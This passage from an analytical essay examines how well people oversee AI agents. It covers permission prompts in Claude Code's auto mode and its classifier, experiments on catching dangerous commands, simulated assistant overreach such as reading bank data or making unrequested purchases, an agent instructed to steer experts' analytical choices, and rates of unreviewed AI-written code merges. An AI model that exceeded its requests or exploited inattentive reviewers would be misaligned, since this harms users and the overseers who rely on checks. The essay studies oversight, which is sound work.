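The agent's authority can change from one software version to the next, even within auto mode. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a repository's main branch as an action that auto mode blocked by default. By late November, the default rules allowed it, though the classifier still checked what the push contained and blocked Claude from merging a pull request that no person had approved. A user who stayed in auto mode throughout had given Claude more authority without changing a setting. Measuring delegated authority therefore requires logging the software version and its rules as well as the permission mode.

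On October 15, Anthropic added the permission mode and the classifier's verdict to the logs that organizations can collect from Claude Code. Organizations can now separate actions that the classifier approved from those that a standing rule allowed, so they can report how many actions a person approved and how many received any check at all. These counts can move in opposite directions. When someone with broad standing rules switches to auto mode, they may approve fewer of the agent's actions while the classifier checks commands that nobody checked before.

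## Does a human approval mean that a person decided?

Organizations can now tell from their logs which of an agent's actions a person approved. But an approval only shows that somebody clicked a button, not whether they read the command or would have noticed if it were dangerous.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. It takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But these figures could also come from users who pay close attention. Users may have preferences about the choices in a plan, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a different approach. Even a careful user would find little to object to in a request to run a project's tests.

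Better reviewing would barely change the approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who stops every dangerous command has an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than a user who stops none, and that difference would be too small to detect among rejections for other reasons. To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, researchers have to show them one and see what they do.

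### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

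The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these figures, having a person check the commands that auto mode allows would add six catches and raise the combined rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were less likely to stop the commands that auto mode allowed (5.2%) than those it blocked (14.6%).

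A catch rate can make a reviewer look better than it is, since software that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Excessive blocking probably doesn't explain auto mode's lead, because auto mode rarely blocked ordinary actions in Anthropic's March tests.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline may be due to fatigue, or people who click without reading may have been overrepresented among the testers who reached 50 prompts, because they get through prompts faster. Either way, fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

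If the number of prompts wears people down, supervising several agents will wear them down sooner. If each agent sends 25 prompts an hour, for example, someone supervising one agent will reach 50 prompts in two hours, and someone supervising five will reach 50 in 24 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control" for the number of agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate.

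The experiment may understate how well developers review commands in their own code. A developer who knows a folder holds the only copy of some customer records has a good reason to stop a command that deletes it, while a tester in somebody else's disposable environment has much less to lose. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual, because they knew someone was evaluating them and each met a dangerous command within a single session, whereas a developer might go weeks without seeing one.

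Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. A modest bias wouldn't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% figure may not reflect how people perform in other settings.

### When people stop more

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people could do much better. In this preregistered study, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked for, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as trying to read the user's bank transactions or buy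 a $25 lounge pass.

One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | All overreaching actions stopped |
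|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| AI model decides some actions | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| Person writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

When Yan's participants decided on every action, they stopped 60% of the overreach, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. Several differences between the studies could account for this. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon learned to expect it. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, and nobody needs technical knowledge to understand "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". The effect of a shell command, by contrast, can depend on a single option that is easy to miss. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes and had no other work to do. They were told to make decisions "like supervising a new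 assistant", whereas a permission prompt in a coding session interrupts work the person is trying to finish.

The two studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Yan's second group suggests that showing people fewer, more suspicious requests isn't enough. The AI model passed only ten actions to each participant, including all seven cases of overreach, yet people were no better at stopping them.

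The 40% approval rate also isn't quite a failure rate, because a participant may have read the offer of $12 travel insurance and decided to buy it. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which does little harm. If that call is excluded, the approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%.

These people denied 60% of the overreach but only about 6% of the necessary actions, which is stronger evidence that they exercised judgment. Someone clicking "allow" or "deny" without reading would have denied both kinds of action at about the same rate.

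Writing rules in advance gave people less protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 actions that went ahead in this group despite exceeding the user's request, 133 (90%) had a participant's approval, so a log would show a human in the loop for them.

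Selection can't fully explain this group's higher approval rate. The people who saw a prompt may have been more willing to say yes, since anyone firmly opposed could have chosen "never". But 31 of the 35 participants chose to have the assistant ask before spending money, and 19 of them approved the travel insurance. Even if the other four would all have refused, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 35% of the people who decided on every action. Yan can't say why. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel that they have already been careful.

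Some participants also approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. In 56 cases, someone in this group was asked to allow an action after saying beforehand that the assistant should never take it, and in 24 of those cases they allowed it. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, but they had no real money or privacy at stake, and Yan didn't collect their reasons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so asking about that feeling wouldn't have revealed the difference in protection.

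### When there is no wrong answer to catch

Catch rates are useful when there is something a reviewer should stop, but many expert decisions have several reasonable answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume the expert still makes these choices when an agent does the work.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative and then recommended whether to expand or end the program. During the evaluation, they faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that one decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar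 spent.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor in each decision, and the agent had instructions to argue for that option. The participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

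Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched the coin flip about half the time. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. This difference would be 0 if the agent never influenced the choice and 100 if it always determined it.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. A recommendation's share was 17 points higher when the agent favored it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, though, the randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who approves only the final recommendation may therefore be approving the result of choices that the agent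 influenced much earlier.

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. An organization that asked these experts to justify their decisions in writing would have received plausible reasons with little sign that many came from the agent.

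*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, cites the trial in warning that "Formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision". The trial supports that warning, but following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. Both options were defensible, and a participant may have found the agent's argument convincing. The agent also seems to have improved the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without AI. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

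The concern is larger when many organizations use the same model. Suppose 100 teams analyze similar data, and without AI they would split evenly between two methods. If they all used an agent that favors one method, and followed it as often as these participants did, about 86 would choose that method. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, although much of it came from the shared model.

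The trial was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But an effect of 72 points is far too large for the late registration to explain. The cooperative was also fictional, so the participants had no stake in it, and they might have resisted more if they'd had to answer for the method they were defending.

It also fits older research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. It also describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as they swayed students, though the agents mostly denied it, while the students admitted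 it. Experience therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgment, and experts' own accounts of how they decided are weak evidence.

### What would show real judgment

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes looking at rejections, edits, the time reviewers take and whether they catch planted errors. Some of these measures can show much more than others about whether a person made the decision.

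A low rejection rate can result from inattentive reviewers missing many errors, as with the bank's loan agent. If 10% of an agent's proposals were wrong and reviewers caught errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers, they would reject only about 1.4% of all proposals for being wrong. A company that assumed the other 98.6% were correct might conclude that the agent was reliable and should have more authority. A record of approvals like this one is not the evidence of reliability that organizations would wait for under the normal-technology thesis.

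An edit shows that someone engaged with at least part of a proposal. It is stronger evidence that a person decided if it changes the substance, such as the amount of a payment or the method of an analysis, because a reviewer can reword a recommendation without changing the agent's choice.

Review time is more useful for identifying bad reviews than for confirming good ones, since a reviewer who takes five minutes may have spent them on something else. A quick decision can also be a real one. Yan's participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each and still distinguished overreach from necessary actions fairly well. A company should therefore compare review times with how long the material takes to read.

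Seeded-flaw tests, which plant known errors among real proposals, provide the most direct evidence. A reviewer who is a real check should stop most of the planted errors and approve nearly all of the sound proposals. The planted errors need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, and there must be enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

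Judgment calls need another method, since there is no error to plant. As in the 86% trial, an organization can randomly vary which defensible option the agent recommends and measure how often people choose it. Or it can record the expert's view before the agent gives its own. The researchers suggest having agents ask for the user's position first or present the best case for both sides, 凤凰网 reports. Asking first would show when people change their minds, though it may not stop them from deferring. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

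## Which decisions do people keep and which do they hand over?

An agent makes many choices without asking for approval. A coding agent, for example, picks file names, software libraries and cut-off dates, and the user may see only the finished program.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes these choices in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026.

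### How the classifier counts a decision

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the transcript of a session, lists the meaningful decisions in it and sorts them into planning and execution decisions. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. The model then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude.

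On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Suppose the manager of an online shop tells Claude Code to remove inactive customers from the database, keep the order history and write the script in Python. Claude tries the script on a copy of the database, then runs it on the real one. The manager then asks for a list of the customers it removed. A classifier might count nine decisions:

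| Decision | Kind | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inactive customers | Planning | Manager |
| Keep the order history | Planning | Manager |
| List the customers removed | Planning | Manager |
| Try the script on a copy first | Planning | Claude |
| Write the script in Python | Execution | Manager |
| Count customers as inactive after 12 months without a login | Execution | Claude |
| Delete their records instead of marking them as closed | Execution | Claude |
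| Delete 500 records at a time | Execution | Claude |
| Save the script in the maintenance folder | Execution | Claude |

The manager made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%), which is close to Anthropic's averages.

### When an execution choice sets policy

The 12-month rule is a single line of code, but it determines which customers the shop deletes. A customer who always orders by phone may never log in, and one with a five-year warranty may have no reason to. The manager might have wanted to choose the rule but didn't know there was a choice.

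This rule could also count as planning, since it defines what the script should do. If the classifier classified it that way, the manager's share of planning would fall from 75% to 60% and their share of execution would rise from 20% to 25%, even though the session was the same.

Anthropic's shares weight every decision equally, so the 12-month rule counts as much as the choice of folder. The manager made four of the nine decisions, or 44%. If the rule had a weight of 20 and every other decision a weight of one, the manager's share would be 14%.

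A classifier may also miss a decision if nobody mentions the alternative. Instead of deleting the accounts, Claude could have marked them as closed, which the shop could easily reverse. If Claude never mentioned that option, the transcript contains only a deletion command, and the classifier has to recognize that the command involved a choice.

It is also hard to say who made a decision when Claude proposes something and the user agrees. If Claude had suggested 12 months and the manager had typed "fine", the decision could reasonably be attributed to either of them. In the trial with causal-inference practitioners, people chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time. A high share of planning decisions attributed to users could therefore include many that Claude first suggested.

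### How much work one prompt sets off

Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took after each prompt. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and about one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

Claude took more actions per turn when it made more of the decisions. It took about 8 when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

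Users with more expertise in the task also got more work out of each prompt. A typical prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output when the user appeared to be a novice, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words when the user appeared to be an expert. Part of this gap arises because experts do different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and several other factors, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

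An AI that does more work per prompt doesn't necessarily have more authority. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but specifies exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Claude may take a dozen actions to write that script and still have less discretion than it would if it took five actions to fulfill a vague request.

Experts' sessions also went better. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions achieved it 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. People therefore gave the agent longer stretches of work in the sessions where it succeeded more often, as the normal-technology thesis would predict. However, a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. It rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse,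 so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert.

### Decisions outside the sessions

Anthropic's shares cover only the work that people gave to Claude, so they leave out a developer who makes a risky database change by hand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers when they choose to work without a coding agent. It found that 59% of respondents did so when the task would be faster or easier to do themselves, 51% when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill, and 38% when guiding the agent would take more effort than the task. None of these three reasons concerns how much harm a mistake could do.

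People can also have the agent check the work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes research by Tang and colleagues on 11,579 sessions with the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers rarely specified a task fully at the start, and they left some of the work of understanding and validating code to the agent. A user can decide what counts as done, which Anthropic treats as planning, and then rely on the agent to judge whether the work meets that standard.

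Anthropic left out sessions in which a program, rather than a person, may be giving Claude its instructions. These include runs started with a single command and no further conversation, and runs through the software kit developers use to build Claude Code into other tools. It also left out use through other companies' code editors. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. In its January 2026 Economic Index, it also found that automated use dominated traffic from customers' own software.

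Leaving out automated runs could hide a large change. If half of all planning decisions moved into automated runs where Claude made every one of them, users' overall share would fall from 70% to 35%, while the published figure for interactive sessions stayed at 70%. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because whoever sets up an automated run makes some of the planning decisions in advance.

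The kind of work also changed over the seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. A wrong command on a live system can do more damage than a wrong edit to unmerged code, so Claude's execution decisions may have become more consequential even if its share of them stayed the same.

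### Can a model tell who decided?

Anthropic compared the classifiers' labels with data that Claude Code records automatically. In more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or changing code, the code had changed. This is good evidence that the classifiers can recognize the type of work, but recognizing who made a decision is harder. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger AI model on most sessions, though two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic says some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

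A classifier that has to choose between two answers will choose one even if neither fits. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the made-up example of a question about users' attitudes toward running, where Claude might conclude that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Similarly, a classifier that must attribute every decision to the user or Claude has no good way to record a decision they reached together.

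To check the classifier's answers, several people could judge who made each decision in some short public sessions without seeing those answers. If the people disagreed with each other, a single percentage would look more precise than it is.

### Who leads in ordinary chat

Chat covers a much wider range of decisions than coding. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's consumer chatbot in April and May 2026. A model rated each on a five-level scale, from the AI acting alone to complete human control. It placed 72% at the fourth level, where a person leads and the AI assists, and 18% at the two lowest levels, where the person contributes little or nothing beyond the request.

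People left the most to the AI when the result was easy to check. The two lowest levels accounted for 59% of conversations about making presentations but only 5% of conversations about personal medical guidance. The normal-technology thesis predicts this pattern, though chat makes it easier for people to stay in charge. Someone has to act on a chatbot's advice about a medicine before it has any effect, whereas a coding agent can delete records itself.

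People still brought serious matters to the chatbot. Shao and colleagues rated 56% of the tasks as consequential or high-stakes, for example because they affected outsiders or were hard to undo. Anthropic (2026), in describing the program that supplied the data, reports this as over half of Claude conversations. But the 56% excludes the third of conversations that contained no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Bringing the AI a high-stakes task also doesn't necessarily mean handing over the decision, since someone who gets help with a contract may still decide whether to sign it.

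As the stakes rose, the share of conversations in which people used the AI's output unchanged fell from 21% for the most trivial tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. However, people also substantially reworked the output less often for high-stakes tasks (52%) than for consequential ones (60%), and more often asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken oversight where it matters most. Asking for explanations might also be a sensible way for someone to check legal advice they couldn't have written themselves.

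The researchers tested each rating question on ten public conversations and revised the instructions until the model agreed with them on all ten. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they tuned the instructions on the same conversations.

### Leaving value judgments to an AI

Someone can lead a conversation and still let the AI make the decision. A person might spend an hour describing their marriage to a chatbot, ask whether to leave, and do what it says. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of delegation in 1.5 million conversations with the same chatbot from one week in December 2025.

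They defined "value judgment distortion potential" as occurring when users delegate moral judgments and their understanding of their own values to the AI. "Action distortion potential" occurs when users largely delegate actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to an estranged parent. A third measure concerns false beliefs rather than delegation. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation for severity, and Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates:

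| Severity | Value judgments | Rate | Actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | 1 in 70 | Seeks direction on minor decisions | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | Regularly has the AI judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 | Regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | 1 in 113 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | Hands over many decisions across areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

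The severe rates are low partly because the definition of severe is strict. The moderate rates matter at least as much for measuring delegation, since they include people who hand over significant decisions but not control of their whole lives. Sharma and colleagues illustrate scale with a service that handles 100 million conversations a day. About 900,000 of those would involve moderate or severe delegation of actions.

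The most common form was complete scripting, where the AI writes the exact words and the user appears to send them. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages and gave instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before sending. Users mostly asked for this help and seldom objected. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three measures, compared with under 1% of those about software.

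These ratings measure the potential for harm, which may not occur. For example, someone who can't find the words for a condolence letter may send the AI's version and feel that it expresses what they meant. In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, usually by expressing regret about sending a message the AI had drafted. The true rate is probably higher, because few people return to a conversation to say they regret something.

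User approval is a poor guide here. In a separate sample of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgment or taken an action that didn't reflect their values.

Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been delegating more personal decisions, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. For example, complaints about basic mistakes may have made up less of the sample as Claude made fewer of them.

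The ratings are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, a model that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The researchers also removed purely technical conversations before rating the rest, because they considered them largely unrelated to people's values. If the shop's manager had asked the chatbot for a deletion script, the filter would probably have removed the conversation, and the choice of which customers to delete would not have been rated. In the Claude Code study, the same choice could count as one execution decision among many.

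## How much AI-written code is merged without human review?

A colleague can review a pull request before anyone merges it, even if an agent wrote the code without asking for approval. To measure how often teams skip this review, researchers need to know which pull requests contain AI-written code and whether a person reviewed them, both of which are hard to determine.

### How researchers detect AI-written code

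Some coding agents, such as Devin, open pull requests from their own accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub, which makes these pull requests easy to count. Others work through the developer's account, and the main evidence of their work is a label they add to their commits, the saved edits that make up a pull request. Developers can switch the label off, some ways of merging remove it, and AI suggestions that a developer accepts while typing are not labeled.

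Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, identified AI-written pull requests by known account names, branch names and commit labels, and treated the rest as human unless GitHub marked the author as a bot. The human group in a study like this contains some undetected AI-written code, which can make the two groups look more alike than they are. Label counts are also unstable. Amplifying, which tracks agents' public activity, warns in *Coding Agents* (2026) that some of its counts can vary by 30–40% between runs.

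Two recent counts cover open-source code. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked for agents listed as co-authors in about a million repositories that support critical software. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) looked for any sign of an agent in the 600 most recent public pull requests.

Most company code is private, so figures for it come from surveys and from vendors whose tools process the code. The research firm DX asks developers how much of their code AI wrote, most recently in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). Their answers cover unlabeled AI code, but they are guesses, and DX warns that developers may overstate their use of AI if they think it makes them look productive. Two vendors, Kodus and Mergify, count labels in their customers' code. Kodus reports its results in *State of AI Code Review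 2026* (2026), and Danjou (2026) reports Mergify's in *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones*.

| Source | What it measures | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| AI World | Pull requests to critical open-source projects with an agent as co-author | 2% in October 2025, 10% in May 2026 |
| Amplifying | Recent public pull requests with any sign of an agent | 21% in August 2026 |
| Danjou | Merged changes in private code with an AI label | about 14% over 90 days |
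| Kodus | Customers' pull requests that declare an AI co-author | 0.8%, rising to 30% in eight months |
| DX | Developers' estimates of how much code AI wrote | 22% in late 2025, 27.4% in early 2026, 51.9% in spring 2026 |

The counts based on labels are minimums. Developers may have changed their habits more slowly than the steep rises suggest. The number of organizations using Kodus each month grew about 17-fold, and the median pull request on its platform more than doubled in size, but size barely changed among the 24 teams that Kodus could follow throughout. Kodus doesn't report the same check for AI co-authorship, so new customers may also account for much of the rise in AI co-authorship.

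DX's figure nearly doubled in one quarter, but the sample also changed, from more than 500 companies to more than 400. DX also changed how it interpreted the answers. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) presented them as the share of merged code that AI wrote. A quarter later, DX treated them as estimates of how much coding work developers delegate to AI, because it assumed developers were recalling how often they ask AI for help.

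In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and Degueule (2026) estimated that 22–29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had used coding agents, but they counted a project even if an agent had contributed only once.

None of these shares measures delegated authority. An engineer who writes half the code by hand and merges the agent's half unread has given up more control than one who has an agent write every line, then reads it all and rewrites the doubtful parts, because the second engineer still decides what goes into the product.

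### What counts as no human review?

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix how an app displays dates. The programmer reads the agent's edits on their own computer and opens a pull request from their own account. Automated tests run, and a review bot posts a comment. The programmer replies that the bot is mistaken, then merges the change. Whether a study counts this as reviewed depends on its rule:

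| A change counts as reviewed if... | The date fix |
|---|---|
| GitHub holds any review record, including a bot's | Reviewed |
| Any person, including the author, took part in the discussion | Reviewed |
| Someone other than the author commented or reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Someone other than the author merged it | Not reviewed |

GitHub doesn't record whether the programmer read the code, or whether a colleague who approved the change had read it. Similarly, a log of permission prompts doesn't show whether anyone considered the command.

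The answer can also depend on whose account the agent uses. If the agent had opened the same pull request from its own account, the programmer would no longer be the author, so their reply would count as feedback from another person. Agarwal and colleagues point out that independent review looks more common for agents' code than for human code if the agent is counted as the author, but much less common if the agent is counted as a tool.

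Reviews by bots make the numbers even harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of AI agents' pull requests were reviewed, a slightly higher share than for human pull requests in the same repositories. But AI agents were the only reviewers for 58% of those reviewed pull requests, so only about 30% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review by a person.

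A missing human review doesn't mean that a bot decided to merge, because a bot's review is usually only advice. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that when AI reviewers were the only reviewers, they commented on the change without approving or rejecting it. Developers merged 45% of those pull requests, compared with 68% of those where only people had commented.

### The 80% figure from *On Autopilot?*

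The best-known estimate comes from Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues' *On Autopilot?* (2026). They started with AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests to popular GitHub projects, and added 174,567 pull requests by humans from the same projects and period. They counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody except its creator and AI bots had given feedback.

According to the paper's abstract, people merged without explicit review about 80% of AI-co-authored pull requests from contributors who had no prior code ownership. The detailed results give 87% for that group and 79% for all contributors who worked with AI.

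| Who opened the pull request | Merged | Merged without outside human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
| A person working with AI | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| A person working with AI, no prior code ownership | 13,618 | 86.8% |
| A person, no AI detected | 140,042 | 19.8% |
| A person, no AI detected, no prior code ownership | 80,396 | 23.0% |

The gap between people working with and without AI is very large, but so is the gap between agents with their own accounts and agents that use a person's. Part of the second gap must come from how review is defined. Someone who instructs Devin and then comments on its pull request counts as an outside reviewer, but someone who does the same with an agent that uses their account counts as the author, so their comments don't count as review.

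Many contributors with "no prior code ownership" may have been trusted colleagues with permission to merge their own work. Gao and colleagues checked who had last edited each line just before the project's first AI-co-authored pull request. An engineer who joined the team a week later would count as a non-owner, as would a longtime developer using a second account. If the contributors were strangers, someone with permission to merge must have accepted their code without leaving a comment.

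When non-owners used AI, their changes took about four hours to merge on average, compared with 3.7 days when they didn't. That speed suggests light review but doesn't prove it. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may have used AI mainly for easy tasks, but they didn't compare the tasks.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports both a very low and a very high figure from the same collection. The study started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Of these, 1,249 had no human comments, including 595 of the 6,774 that were merged, or about 9%.

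They then read 364 merged pull requests that did have human comments. In 79%, the agent made no revisions at anyone's request and reviewers made no edits themselves. Reviewers visibly shaped the code in 15%, and the rest were unclear.

The 79% may include merges that someone read carefully without finding anything to change, so it isn't a rate of unreviewed merges. The 9% doesn't show that people examined the other 91%, because a comment can be as short as "thanks". The share that someone read properly could be almost anywhere between these figures, and records of comments and edits can't narrow the range much.

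### Did unreviewed merges become more common in 2026?

Amplifying samples merged agent pull requests and checks whether each had a human reviewer other than its author. Its headline figure covers repositories that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) reports that 44.3% of 230 pull requests from May 7 to June 5, 2026, had no human reviewer other than the author. Amplifying's figure for July 16 to August 14 was 54.5% of 268 pull requests.

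If these were simple random samples, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a rise this large. The rise is about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5 (*p* ≈ 0.02) and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 points.

However, the mix of agents had changed. The later sample included ZCode, an agent missing from the earlier one, and only 13.3% of its pull requests in these repositories had a human reviewer. The smallest count that gives this percentage is 2 of 15, so there were at least 15 ZCode pull requests. Removing 15 lowers the later share without a human reviewer from 54.5% to 52.6%, and the rise is no longer statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.07). If there were 30 ZCode pull requests, removing them all would lower the share to 50.4%.

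Amplifying also samples up to 120 pull requests from each agent, however common the agent is. In one week, it counted about 514,000 pull requests marked as Claude Code's and fewer than 8,000 marked as Devin's. Weighting the review rates of the five agents with complete data by their weekly volume reverses the trend, with the unreviewed share falling from about 59% to 55%. This is mainly because Claude Code's review rate rose from 33% to 44%, a change that is uncertain because the sample is small. The weights are rough, since they cover all pull requests rather than merged ones in established repositories, but the two samples still don't establish that people are reviewing less.

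Agarwal and colleagues cover a longer period, using data from 2,860 GitHub projects that had used agents. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. Over the same period, the median time to merge an agent's pull request grew from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

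In these projects, people first merged much of the agents' work unchecked and later started reviewing it. This doesn't fit either side's prediction well, since the normal-technology thesis and the bottleneck argument both imply that checks will loosen over time.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast their finding with that of Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings can be true if people now look at more of the agents' pull requests but spend less effort on each.

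The 12% from February and Amplifying's 54.5% from August are based on different definitions of human review, so they don't show a sudden collapse in review. Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed by a human even if its author is the only person in the discussion, while Amplifying requires someone else to take part.

### How often people merge their own code

Programmers merged a lot of their own code before agents could write it. CodePulse's *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* (2026) found that authors merged 71% of pull requests themselves in 2025, up from 68% in 2024. The company also reported that 90% of changes over 1,000 lines had no formal review, up from 83%. These figures cover all of public GitHub, including single-developer projects. They also include AI-written code, so they aren't a purely human baseline.

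*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) separates the two. Submitters merged 58% of the merged human pull requests and 78% of the agents'. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found a moderate gap when they averaged across projects, and the table shows how much its size depends on the definition:

| Measure of merged pull requests | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: no outside human feedback (people working with AI, compared with people without it) | 79% | 20% |
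| *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*: merged by the submitter | 78% | 58% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: nobody besides the author took part, project average | 75% | 52% |
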